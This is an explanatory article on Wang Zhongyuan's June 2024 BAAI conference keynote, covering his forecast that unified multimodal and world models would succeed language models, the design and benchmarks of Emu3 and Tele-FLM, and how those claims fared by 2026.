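# Wang Zhongyuan's 2024 BAAI Conference keynote on the state of large models

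## The speech, the speaker and how it was reported

On 14 June 2024, Wang Zhongyuan gave the annual progress report of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) at the opening of its conference in Beijing. BAAI, also called the Zhiyuan Institute, is a state-backed nonprofit, and Wang had been its president for only a few months. He argued that language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would not be enough for AI to perceive and understand the physical world. He said models that learn from text, images and video together would have to replace them, and that AI would then move from computers into robots and other devices. He also presented the institute's new releases, including a collection of software that BAAI, as a neutral organization, builds for the whole industry to share.

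The forecast matters chiefly because the institute acted on it. BAAI had launched China's first large language model in 2021, but Wang told the business news site Jiemian (界面新闻) in *专访智源王仲远* (2026) that by June 2026 it no longer did any research on pure language models. Language models kept improving in the meantime. In *AI浪潮｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下* (2026), an interview with 贝壳财经, the finance service of the Beijing News, Wang himself said their abilities in programming, mathematics and science already count as artificial general intelligence.

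### The vocabulary of the speech

The Chinese term *da moxing*, "large model", means a big neural network that has learned from broad data and can be used for many tasks. The term covers more than language models, which learn by predicting the next token, such as a piece of a word. The large models in BAAI's 2024 report included a system that steers a robot using camera video and another that predicts the shapes of biological molecules.

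China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) defines multimodal models as those that handle several types of data, "such as text, images, audio and video". Many are language models to which engineers have added an image or video component. Wang favoured native multimodal models, which learn from all these types of data from the start of training. Embodied AI perceives and acts through a physical body, such as a humanoid robot or a single mechanical arm.

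An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download. BAAI and most reporters prefer the looser phrase "open source", which covers quite different degrees of openness. The fullest account of the conference, *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) by Synced, an English-language site on AI research, describes three examples. BAAI had released the weights, training code and training data for its small Bunny models. It had opened Tele-FLM-52B, a language model built with China Telecom, along with details of the training, such as the proportions in which it mixed the data. It promised to release Emu 3, the native multimodal model at the centre of the speech, gradually after safety evaluations and further training.

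Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can, though there is no agreed test for when it has arrived. Wang told 贝壳财经 that he once thought the super-intelligent assistant of science fiction was forty or fifty years away, but that ChatGPT made him think it was four or five years away, meaning 2027 or 2028 if counted from 2023. He now says, however, that most of what has arrived is AGI for the digital world, and that AGI for the physical world is still far away. His 2024 speech already made this distinction.

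### The institute and its new president

Jiang (2024) reports in the South China Morning Post article *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* that BAAI was founded in November 2018 and is backed by the Beijing municipality and the Chinese science and technology ministry. Zhang Hongjiang was its founding chairman. Its later chairman, Huang Tiejun, is quoted in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) as saying that the institute's task is to do "what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". It had only about 100 employees in 2023.

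BAAI's reputation came from its Wudao models, the first of which appeared early in 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. Wudao 2.0 followed at the end of May 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although parameter count is a poor measure of how well a model works. It was trained on 4.9 terabytes of text and images, and could write essays and classical couplets and describe and generate pictures. So BAAI was working on multimodal models three years before Wang made them the centre of its plans. Several researchers from the project went on to lead well-known start-ups. For that reason, people in the industry have called BAAI the "Whampoa Academy" of Chinese large models, after the military school that trained a generation of officers (罗, 2026, *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型*, Beijing News).

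Wang came to BAAI from industry. *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, an entry in the unsigned online index LabIndex, reports that he took three degrees in computer science at Renmin University of China, then worked at Microsoft Research Asia and at Facebook, where he built a service that links names in text to the people and things they refer to. At the delivery company Meituan, he built a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) for food and entertainment. From 2020 he was a vice-president of technology at the short-video company Kuaishou. According to the same entry, he was appointed at BAAI in February 2024 to succeed Huang.

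That index is the only source for the month. The interview in 贝壳财经 supports the outline of Wang's career: he spent more than six years at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, was a vice-president at a large internet company (unnamed in the article), and moved to BAAI early in 2024. In the interview, he described his field as natural language processing, knowledge graphs and multimodal AI, in both research and products. He was therefore already familiar with language models when he said they would not suffice.

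He also explained the move. In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, he taught a class on AI to third-graders and showed them how it could write their compositions and solve their math problems. A girl asked what was left for them to learn if AI could do everything. Wang said the question touched him deeply and made him think about his own part in a change that might last decades. He concluded that the early years of such a technology called for frontier research and for care that people put it to good use, and that a research institute was the place for both. He gave this account more than two years after his appointment, while speaking for the institute he runs, so it is better evidence of how he understands the job than of how he got it.

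### The conference in June 2024

The 2024 conference was the sixth in a yearly series that the Chinese industry calls its "Spring Festival Gala", after the television show most of the country watches at New Year. The guests who draw the crowds change with the field, as the National Business Daily showed in *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026). In 2023 they were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2024 they were the founders and technical chiefs of Chinese model companies, then competing in what the press called the "war of a hundred models". Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, needed staff to help him get away from the audience after his panel.

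Speakers at the conference had already argued a year earlier that language models were not enough. In June 2023, Yann LeCun, then the best-known critic of language models among the field's leading scientists, spoke by video from Paris, at four in the morning his time. According to the Phoenix Tech article *对话智源王仲远* (董, 2026), he called large language models a dead end because they could not plan, reason or understand the physical world, and he proposed "world models" as the alternative. Wang was therefore repeating part of a familiar criticism in 2024. The new element was that the president of the host institute made it the basis of a research plan, before an audience that had come in large part to see the founders of language-model companies.

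Huang presided over the opening ceremony. According to Synced, the two-day programme brought together more than 200 scholars and industry figures, including speakers from OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Aditya Ramesh, who led the OpenAI teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL·E, discussed the future of multimodal models with Saining Xie of New York University. Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University talked with Huang about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Wang also sat on a panel with the heads of four Chinese model companies, Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and ModelBest. They discussed technical approaches, open versus closed research, and how to make money. In a later talk reported by the news site 环球网, Huang recalled that a five-level timetable for AGI and a framework of its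 risks were also presented at the conference.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which works across text, voice and images. China Daily described the launch as a worldwide sensation. Until then, each job usually had its own model: Stable Diffusion made pictures from text, Sora made video from text, and GPT-4V described images in words. GPT-4o was a step towards a single model for all of these, so when Wang called for unified models, OpenAI, the leading American company, was already moving in that direction.

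The idea about robots was not new either. In March 2024 Zhang Hongjiang had told a forum in Beijing that the most exciting use of multimodal models was to give robots a brain. *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), a record by the China Development Research Foundation, gives his example of a robot that is told to pick the extinct animal out of a pile of toys and takes the dinosaur. Earlier robots could fetch an object by name but could not work out which object a description referred to.

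Wang Haifeng, the chief technology officer of the search company Baidu, also spoke at the conference on 14 June. He argued that large models offer a path to AGI because the technology is general and its abilities are broad. Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI* lists multimodal advances and software agents among his evidence. Both men saw large models as the path to AGI, but Wang Zhongyuan's claim was narrower and more testable because he specified which kind of large model would have to come next.

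### What the reporters made of it

The June reports differ widely in emphasis. Jiang, writing from the hall, led with BAAI as a nonprofit offering free models and tools to speed up the adoption of AI in China "amid US attempts to curb its access to advanced technologies". The keynote passages he quotes are about the institute's standing, with Wang calling BAAI "committed to frontier, strategic, and original research" and crediting it with "extraordinary contributions" to the industry's technology. Only Jiang's report describes BAAI's political position, including its public backers and a visit from Premier Li Qiang in March 2024. He also compares BAAI's download count with that of Meta's Llama 3, which gives a sense of scale but no independent judgement of the models.

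Jiang's report uses technical terms loosely. It groups the new releases under "large language models", including Emu 3, the search model BGE and the models behind a robot for heart ultrasound. This blurs a distinction that Wang's forecast depends on, because Emu 3 was BAAI's example of what should come after the language model.

Synced paraphrases Wang's technical argument in four short paragraphs, with no direct quotations from him. The rest of the long article covers the institute's results by field, from language models to robots, biology and the software collection FlagOpen, and cites no one outside the institute on their merit. It describes five of BAAI's products as a "world's first" and at one point says the institute "proudly" presents its software. It also describes the conference both as beginning "today" and as having already ended on 15 June. The article reads like an announcement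 that an editor lightly updated, and most of the text probably came from BAAI. It doesn't mention the city and ministry funding, the American restrictions or how much robots still had to improve.

In the trade newspaper China Electronics News, *人形机器人攻关是生态工程* (王 and 张, 2024) led with that last subject, drawing on an interview Wang gave during the conference. He advised people to look soberly at the rush of investment into humanoid robots and accept that the field might go through a slump in the next few years. He said research institutes should keep working through it. Otherwise, when humanoids had their "ChatGPT moment", people in China would again ask why the country had not produced an OpenAI.

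He was cautious because, by his count, five to ten large models of worldwide influence came out every month, while robot hardware took years to go from one version to the next. Robotics also had no equivalent of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled pictures that he credited for the breakthrough in image recognition. He thought humanoids would need at least several more years to enter factories and homes. These remarks are consistent with the keynote, but a reader who had only Synced's version would expect the move into the physical world sooner than Wang did.

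The newspaper article quotes only Wang and omits both the forecast about language models and the FlagOpen tools. Its list of BAAI's robot systems claims a "world's first" for Open6DOR and NaVid, the same two as in Synced's list, and in nearly the same words, which again suggests that both articles drew on a text from the institute. Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024), on the release of Emu3 on 21 October, also relies on BAAI's own words, taking its statement by Wang from a press release. The October date corrects the June article, which had already described the model as launched.

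The evidence for the speech itself is uneven in quality. Wang's quoted sentences from the stage are the general ones in Jiang. The quotations in 王 and 张 are fuller and more interesting, but they come from remarks he made to journalists, not to the conference audience. His central claim, that attaching other kinds of data to a language model is "not the ultimate technological trajectory", comes from Synced, and the wording may be his, a translator's or a press officer's. The quotation is therefore good evidence of the position he took, but weak evidence of how firmly he put it or whether he attached any conditions.

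Later accounts fill some of the gaps, though they are obviously biased. At a small press briefing in June 2026, Wang showed a slide tracing a route from language models through multimodal models and world models to AGI in the physical world. 董 describes it as a roadmap from 2024. Wang also told 罗 that BAAI had followed its forecasts of several years before and was not chasing a trend. The 2024 paraphrase supports the general direction and includes the phrase "world model". It does not show that the term already had the precise meaning Wang gave it in 2026, which was a model that predicts the next physical state.

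## The route Wang predicted from language models to world models

Wang began by crediting language models, in Synced's paraphrase, with understanding and reasoning, which he thought general AI would need. Engineers had also extended these models to images by training a separate component to convert an image into a form the model can process much as it processes text. They can also connect an image generator for the output. Wang accepted that this approach improves both understanding and generation, but he argued that it would not produce an AI that perceives and understands the physical world.

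He expected the next stage to be a unified model that takes in and produces text, images and video and can be extended to other kinds of data. This model would then develop towards a world model. From there he saw two paths, both leading towards AGI. In one, large models would enter smart devices as agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks, and then move into the physical world as embodied AI. In the other, they would give scientists a new way to represent knowledge, which would speed up the discovery of laws at the microscopic scale.

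Synced's summary gives few reasons for any of this. The clearest, given in its description of BAAI's products, is that existing models had isolated abilities. Sora, for example, could generate video but not understand it. Huang Tiejun gave a fuller argument in an interview that appears in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* (2026). He said that a system cannot be called general intelligence if every kind of data needs its own architecture and patches. He also thought that developers were running out of language data, but that data about the physical world has no such limit.

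These are good reasons to want a single model, but they don't show that a language model with added parts must fail. To show that, BAAI would have to find a limit on what such systems can do, or build a unified model that does better.

In his conference interview with 王 and 张, Wang said humanoid robots would need at least three to five years to enter either factories or homes, which puts the earliest date between mid-2027 and mid-2029. Besides the slow hardware and missing training data, he pointed to fragmented research, with different groups working separately on the "brain" that plans, the "cerebellum" that controls movement, and the applications. He thought agents, by contrast, might become the breakout use of large models. They could run on a phone or computer first and "enter" a robot later.

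### How Emu3 works

Emu3 was BAAI's attempt to build the unified model. The institute previewed it in the speech and released it four months later. Jiang reports in *Beijing AI academy launches new multimodal model in 'largest tech contribution'* (2024) that Wang called it the institute's "largest technological contribution in recent years". *Emu3*, by Wang Xinlong, Zhang Xiaosong and colleagues (2024), gives the technical account. Wang Zhongyuan and Huang were among the project's three senior leads.

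The method is to turn everything into tokens and train one network to predict the next token. Text already comes in tokens. For pictures, the team trained a separate network, the vision tokenizer, which has a codebook of 32,768 numbers that each stand for a learned visual pattern.

The tokenizer shrinks a 512-by-512-pixel image, for example, by a factor of eight in each direction, to a grid of 64 by 64 cells. It gives each cell one number from the codebook, which turns the image into a string of 4,096 tokens. Since the codebook has 32,768 entries, or 2 to the power of 15, each token carries at most 15 bits, and the whole image fits into about 7.7 kilobytes, roughly a hundredth of its uncompressed size. A second part of the tokenizer can turn the numbers back into pixels, with some loss of detail.

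Video works the same way, except that one grid of 4,096 tokens covers four frames. Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second takes 122,880 tokens at this resolution. The model can handle 131,072 tokens at once, so five seconds is close to its limit.

The team then wrote each training example as a single sequence: a caption, a marker that opens the visual part, a short text giving the resolution, the visual tokens and a closing marker. This order teaches the model to generate visual content from text. In part of the data, the team moved the caption to the end, which teaches the model to describe visual content as well. The model is a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, with 8 billion parameters. It closely follows Meta's Llama 2 but has a larger vocabulary to include the visual tokens.

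Training minimizes the usual loss of a language model, the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on all the earlier tokens. The team set the weight $w_t$ to 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for visual tokens because images would otherwise dominate the training. Even so, one image has about twenty times the total weight of a hundred-token caption. Before weighting, a model that gave all 32,768 visual codes equal probability would have a loss of 15 bits per visual token, while one that gave the correct code a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 3 bits.

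To draw a picture, Emu3 reads the prompt and produces the 4,096 tokens one after another, each depending on all those before it. It continues a video the same way, starting from the tokens of the frames it is given. The team used this to extend two-second clips by eight seconds. This connects Emu3 to the idea of a world model, because a network that continues a video correctly must have learned something about how people and objects move.

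Emu3's parameters were trained from scratch, but its training data depended on other models. An older BAAI model, Emu2, wrote the image captions after the team had fine-tuned it on about a million descriptions written with OpenAI's GPT-4V. After the shared training, the team tuned Emu3 separately for generating images and for answering questions about them. The published scores therefore show that one method and one pretrained model can serve both purposes, but not that a single finished model does both equally well.

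### What the comparisons show

BAAI chose three well-known open models for its headline comparisons, one for each task. The Emu3 team reported that their model beat all three, by very different margins.

Emu3's strongest result is in image generation. Three people judged each image generated from 100 prompts. Overall, they preferred Emu3 to SDXL, a leading version of Stable Diffusion, and rated it about level with DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 5.2, which were closed commercial models. On DPG-Bench, a test with long and detailed prompts, the version of Emu3 tuned on such human preferences scored 81.6, against 74.7 for SDXL and 83.5 for DALL·E 3. Scores on GenEval, which uses short prompts, are harder to compare because GPT-4V expanded the prompts for Emu3 but not for SDXL. Emu3 scored 0.66 and SDXL 0.55, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.74.

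In answering questions about images, Emu3's rival was LLaVA-1.6, a language model with a vision component attached. Wang expected unified models to replace this kind of system, so this comparison matters most for his forecast. Emu3 averaged 62.1 across twelve tests and LLaVA-1.6 averaged 61.7, though LLaVA-1.6 was ahead on eight of them. Large leads in reading text and charts raised Emu3's average, while it trailed by nine points on MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding. The overall result is fairly read as a draw, which is notable for a model that did not start from a trained language model. It gives no sign, however, that the older design has reached a limit.

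In video, Emu3 scored 80.96 on VBench, a set of automatic measures, against 79.76 for OpenSora 1.2. It trailed the open model CogVideoX-5B (81.61) and the closed models Kling (81.85) and Gen-3 (82.32). Emu3's videos contained more movement than those of any of its thirteen rivals, but it came last, by more than eight points, at showing the human action that the prompt asked for.

Nature published a paper on the work, "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models", in early 2026. Huang said in an interview that appears in Geopolitechs that the paper is based on the first version of Emu3, completed in 2024. He also said that BAAI had converted the model to produce actions as tokens too, and that it did as well as models designed for robotics on CALVIN, a benchmark of long manipulation tasks. Publication in Nature means that outside reviewers found the method and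 results sound and important. It doesn't settle whether the rest of the field will have to adopt this approach, especially since the image and video models of 2024 had successors by then.

### The case for other designs

Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, working on the whole image at once. Every other video model in BAAI's comparison used this method. Diffusion models don't need a codebook, whereas Emu3 has to round each cell of an image to one of the 32,768 patterns in its codebook, which loses detail before the transformer predicts anything. When the team encoded videos at 512 by 512 pixels and decoded them again, the quality score they reported corresponds to a typical error of about 19 brightness levels out of 255. Diffusion models are also faster, because they need far fewer steps than a model that generates one token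 at a time.

At the launch of Emu3, Wang said that it removed the need for diffusion (CGTN, 2024). A year later, *Emu3.5* (Cui et al., 2025) described BAAI's next version, which was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos, and kept the objective of predicting the next token. To make generation faster, however, BAAI brought back part of diffusion through a technique called discrete diffusion adaptation. This technique replaces one-by-one generation with parallel prediction in both directions, according to the model's download page (BAAI, *Emu3.5*).

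Huang responds to the case for diffusion by arguing that it produces realistic surfaces but captures little of how the things in a scene relate to each other, and that it cannot handle the way meanings are connected in a language. But a model can use diffusion for vision alone. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Yann LeCun and Saining Xie, trained models from scratch on text, images and video, using next-token prediction for language and diffusion for vision. These are native multimodal models in Wang's sense, so he could be right that such models would come next even if Emu3's way of building them is wrong.

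The best argument for extending a language model is that developers have already spent enormous sums teaching these models facts, reasoning and conversation, and adding a vision component builds on that training. Improving the language model then improves the multimodal model too. LLaVA-1.6 took this approach at about the same size as Emu3 and led on MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge with images. The drawback is that the language model receives only the visual information the vision component passes on, and it needs another component to generate images.

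LeCun's objection goes deeper, because it applies to Emu3 as much as to language models. Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable or irrelevant: the exact ripples on a pond, say, or the texture of a carpet. A model that has to predict every visual token spends much of its capacity on such things. LeCun proposed predicting an abstract representation instead. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models for robots and other machines, gives the general form:

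$$z_t = e_\phi(h_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

The encoder $e_\phi$ compresses the history $h_t$ of the machine's observations and actions into a state $z_t$. The model then predicts the next state from $z_t$ and an action $a_t$, without having to generate an image of it. If a robot is about to lift a cup, the state must capture whether the grip will hold, but it can leave out the pattern on the cup.

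*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) defines a world model by the action in this formula. The machine predicts the outcomes of several possible sequences of actions, compares them and picks the sequence with the best outcome. Because the model describes how the environment behaves rather than how to do one task, engineers can reuse it for other tasks. Emu3 continues a video without choosing among actions in this way. BAAI also adapted Emu3 to produce robot actions, but selecting actions is different from predicting their consequences.

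Abstract prediction also has a weakness, because nobody can tell from looking at the output whether the model has learned the physics. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tested whether a simple readout could recover quantities such as an object's mass from a model's internal state, and separately whether the model's forecasts depended on those quantities. Some models held a quantity that their forecasts did not depend on, and some forecasts depended on a quantity that the readout could not find.

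One form of prediction also probably won't be best for every task. *Physical AI* recommends predicting images where a robot is steered by sight, explicit physical variables where contact and force matter, and abstract states where a task can be judged without pictures. In one of its examples, a model that predicts a few chosen physical variables used about ten minutes of real interaction to learn how to shape plasticine into forms it had not been trained on. That is far less data than 10 trillion tokens of video, though such a model does only one kind of job.

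### What happened to the forecast

Other groups did take up native multimodal models, including Zhou and colleagues and researchers at Meituan, Wang's former employer. Meituan's *LongCat-Next* (2026) puts all types of data into one shared set of tokens, much as Emu3 does. But the Meituan team also wrote in March 2026 that current multimodal systems were still centred on language and often treated other data as "external attachments". The team had an interest in making the alternative look necessary, but if people building unified models still thought the older design dominant 21 months after Wang's speech, the replacement he predicted had clearly not happened yet.

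Meanwhile, language models improved through a method that the reports of his speech don't mention. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Developers had used reinforcement learning to train both models to work through a problem at length before answering. The model attempts many problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and is rewarded when its answer passes a check. This weakens Huang's point about running out of language data, because the model learns from its own attempts and needs far less new human text.

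The same training helped turn language models into agents that use tools and carry out long tasks. Wang's guess that agents would be the breakout application was a good one. In June 2026 he told the China Securities Journal (*世界模型是下一代人工智能的基座模型*, 2026) that programming and autonomous reasoning were improving exponentially and reshaping the whole digital world. BAAI released four agents that month, including one that reviews literature, designs experiments and writes papers. Wang said the price of tokens was one reason that year's craze for OpenClaw, an agent tool, had cooled, since an agent that plans, checks and revises uses far more tokens than a chatbot.

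So agents became useful before unified models had replaced language models, and they have begun to help scientists with work that is mostly reading, reasoning and writing. Neither step required a world model. The order of Wang's route therefore looks wrong, at least for its digital half, and a laboratory that stayed with language models in 2024 gave up much less than one would expect from his argument. This doesn't refute Wang, who is not reported as having said that language models would stop improving, and whose objection concerned the physical world.

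The influence ran both ways. After Emu3.5's main training, Cui and colleagues used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve both its reasoning and its pictures. BAAI's alternative to language models thus came to include a method that had already worked on them.

### From the next token to the next physical state

By June 2026 Wang had a stricter idea of what a world model is, and he told the China Securities Journal that equating video generators with world models was a misuse of the term. He said a video generator will show a pig flying through the sky because it has learned from films as well as from reality and was not trained to be physically accurate. He added that a language model can solve the physics problems in China's university entrance exam without understanding how things interact in the real world. *Research on World Models Is Not Merely Injecting* (2026) supports both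 points with case studies in which language models, video generators and robot systems fail to show real physical understanding or to stay consistent over time.

BAAI's own earlier claims look weak by this standard. In 2024 the institute presented Emu3 as a "multimodal world model", but its evidence about the physical world was mostly generated and continued videos. Emu3.5 was supposed to predict "the next state", but it still did so by predicting tokens of text and images. Wang now counts language-centred and pixel-centred models as two of four existing approaches, alongside models built on three-dimensional structure and on learned visual representations. He said all four were far from a foundation model for the physical world.

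BAAI launched Physis-v0.1 on 12 June 2026 as a fifth approach. An encoder compresses video, depth images, 3D point clouds and measurements of force and touch into one shared "physical state". The model predicts how that state will change, and decoders turn the prediction into whatever output a user needs. Wang described the goal as moving from predicting the next token to "predicting the next physical state".

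Physis predicts a compressed state instead of pixels or frames, as LeCun had recommended at BAAI's own conference in 2023, and in that respect it is a large concession to him. Wang would probably say that force and touch distinguish his approach, since LeCun's has worked mainly with vision. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* offers some support for that. Force remained readable in a model trained on real robot data when the researchers both supplied it as an input and had the model predict it. The same experiments showed that predicting several steps ahead captured position and velocity better than predicting only the next one, so the slogan may be too narrow.

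Huang's public position changed less smoothly. In the interview published after the Nature paper, he had called predicting the next token the core pathway to AGI and said it could handle any type of data. In June, according to 环球网, he described a leap to predicting the next physical state, in a model that was still under development. The two statements are compatible if the essential idea is to predict what comes next from what came before, in any form. But Emu3 was particularly attractive because images and actions could use the same tokens and loss as text, and Physis loses at least part of that simplicity.

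Nobody outside BAAI knows how well the model works. The institute calls it the world's first general world foundation model and says it can reason over long sequences in more than 50 complex physical scenarios. Wang said the field lacks a proper system of evaluation and asked others to help build a common benchmark. Without one, nobody can check whether the model is the first of its kind or general. Wang also stressed that it was only version 0.1.

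His timeline for robots has hardly shortened. CGTN (2026) reports him saying that robots still struggle to judge whether an object is fragile or a situation is dangerous, which people do instinctively. By then, various kinds of robots had begun working in factories and warehouses. Wang thought they could do specific tasks well at a fixed station or on a production line but could not transfer those skills elsewhere. They entered factories perhaps a little ahead of his 2024 timetable, though they are less versatile than "humanoid" suggests. He expected home robots to need a long period of development because of safety, battery life and the variety of household tasks.

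He attributed the problem of generality to the lack of a world model, and expected world models to need at least another three to five years of work. General-purpose robots would then arrive no earlier than 2029 to 2031, whereas his earlier forecast had humanoids arriving between 2027 and 2029. The main obstacle is still data. In 2024 he said robotics lacked an equivalent of ImageNet; in 2026 he hoped that large numbers of working robots would eventually supply one, as the internet had supplied the text for language models. Simulators can provide some of the missing data, but their physics is incomplete, and BAAI was still testing how much simulated data it could use to train a model. Huang predicted superhuman embodied AI for around 2035. Wang was less willing to name a year because, he said, research might stay stuck on one difficulty for three to five years or suddenly break through.

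## The models announced and how their claims held up

The largest model in Wang's June 2024 report was a pure language model, a type he expected other types to replace. It belonged to the Tele-FLM series, which BAAI and China Telecom's AI research institute had built in three sizes, with 52 billion, 102 billion and just over a trillion parameters. Synced calls the largest the world's first "low-carbon" dense language model with a trillion parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. To save computation, the team trained the smallest model first, then enlarged it twice. Training all three reportedly took 2.3 trillion tokens, 112 servers and four months, and used 9% of the industry's standard computing resources.

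Li, Yao and colleagues' *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) covers the smallest model, and the same group's *52B to 1T* (2024) covers the two larger models grown from it. Wang and Huang co-wrote both papers, so the figures are the institute's own.

### How a small model grows into a large one

The method comes from earlier work at BAAI by Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training*. If engineers simply add untrained neurons to a trained network, the outputs of the new neurons disturb everything the network computes. Yao and colleagues therefore multiply the output of each new part by a number called a mask, which starts at 0 and rises to 1 as training continues. For a layer that gains neurons, the new output is:

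$$y' = c \odot \sigma(W'x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $W'$ contains the old and new weights, $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The mask $c$ is 1 for each old neuron and starts at 0 for each new one, so the next layer initially receives what it received before, whatever the new weights are. Transformers rescale a layer's outputs by their average size, which extra zeros would change, so the method leaves masked neurons out of that average.

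A new layer gets a bypass:

$$x_n = c \odot \mathrm{Layer}_n(x_{n-1}) + (1-c) \odot x_{n-1}$$

When a layer's mask is 0, the data skip the layer. At 0.1, a tenth of the result comes from the layer and the rest from the bypass, and at 1 the layer works as normal. In Tele-FLM, each new layer began as a copy of a neighbouring one. The team preferred copying the layers that changed their input least, which were mostly near the middle. The model grew from 64 layers to 80 and then 140, while the list of numbers representing each token grew from 8,192 entries to 10,240 and then 20,480.

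Yao and colleagues had tested the method on small models. It made training up to 2.2 times as fast for BERT and 1.4 times for GPT-2, with comparable or better results on later tasks. These savings are useful but much smaller than the elevenfold reduction that "9%" implies.

### The training behind the trillion parameters

A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a dense model is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) applies the same formula to grown models by adding up the stages. For Tele-FLM, the token counts in *52B to 1T* give these results:

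| Stage | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Operations | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 52B | 52.85 | 2,003 | 6.4 × 10²³ | 69% |
| 102B | 102.3 | 300 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 20% |
| 1T | 1,083.7 | 15.7 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 11% |

The total is about 9.2 × 10²³ operations. The 112 servers held 896 Nvidia A800 chips, which could in theory perform about three times that many operations in four months. Large training runs commonly reach about a third of the theoretical maximum, so the claim about hardware and time is credible. The claim of "zero adjustments and retries" also has some support. Li and colleagues chose the training settings on a 283-million-parameter version, transferred them by formula to the 52-billion-parameter model, and trained that model on 2 trillion tokens in a single run that was stable apart from hardware failures.

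The 9% is harder to accept as a measure of efficiency. Neither paper derives it, and Synced doesn't define the "industry standard". Training a trillion-parameter model from scratch on all 2.3 trillion tokens, a natural baseline, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The Tele-FLM series used 6% of that, but almost entirely because the largest model got very little training. Only 0.7% of the tokens were used to train it at full size, or one token for every 69 parameters. A common rule of thumb is twenty tokens for every parameter, which would be about 22 trillion.

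This comparison is a little unfair, because the large model inherited what the smaller ones had learned. However, about nine-tenths of its parameters were new and were trained on only 15.7 billion tokens. The 9% would be a real saving if the result were as good as a trillion-parameter model trained in the usual way. Li and colleagues write that they could not afford to make that comparison, or even to run a comprehensive set of benchmarks on the largest model. They do report that training remained stable and that the loss fell faster after each enlargement. Synced fairly describes the model as "initial weights" for others to train further. It showed that a network can grow to this size while training stays stable, but the evidence doesn't show that it was a better language model than the smaller versions.

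Later research gives reason to doubt the last step in particular. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, found that beyond a certain growth factor, training the large model from scratch is more efficient. Doubling the number of parameters gave the most reliable gains, and even those shrank as training went on. Tele-FLM's first enlargement was almost exactly a doubling, but its second multiplied the parameters by more than ten. Mallik and colleagues also found that a grown model need not start out behaving like the small one, which BAAI's masks are designed to guarantee. Their best method shrank the inherited weights to 40% of their size and added noise. However, their largest model had only 1.2 billion parameters, and they did not test masks.

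Other results are mixed. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that, with equal computation, growing a model matched or did worse than standard training on several benchmarks. Growing helped when the researchers also moved from easier to harder data as the model grew. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a large model that started as two stacked copies of a smaller one. The team found that models grown this way overtook those that started from random weights, but training the small model for too long seemed to make the large one learn less efficiently. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) also suggests that overtraining the small model limits the benefit. BAAI's small model had already been trained on nearly twice as many tokens as the rule of thumb recommends.

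The general idea of starting a large model from a smaller trained one has lasted, and *Reversible Foundations* (2026) calls it increasingly common. Most of its examples turn dense models into mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtures of experts became the usual way to reach a trillion parameters. For example, inclusionAI's *Ling-1T*, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, uses about 50 billion of them at a time, roughly as many as the smallest Tele-FLM has. It trained on more than 20 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took about six and a half times the computation of the entire Tele-FLM series. China Telecom announced another trillion-parameter model, which it said it had trained on Chinese chips, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*.

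### What a percentage of GPT-4 means

The published results for Tele-FLM are for the 52-billion-parameter model. Synced reports that it was the "strongest open-source model" for Chinese, measured in bits per byte. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, so better predictions give a lower score. Tele-FLM scored 0.646 on Chinese, against 0.759 for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B and 0.897 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The lead is large, but the test texts came from the same kinds of sources as Tele-FLM's training data.

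On five Chinese tests of knowledge and comprehension, the order reversed, with Qwen1.5-72B averaging 80.5 and Tele-FLM 71.1. In English, Tele-FLM roughly matched the original 65-billion-parameter Llama and fell well short of Llama 2 70B. It was a respectable open model for its size and cost, but the claim that it was the "strongest" held only on the measure that suited it best.

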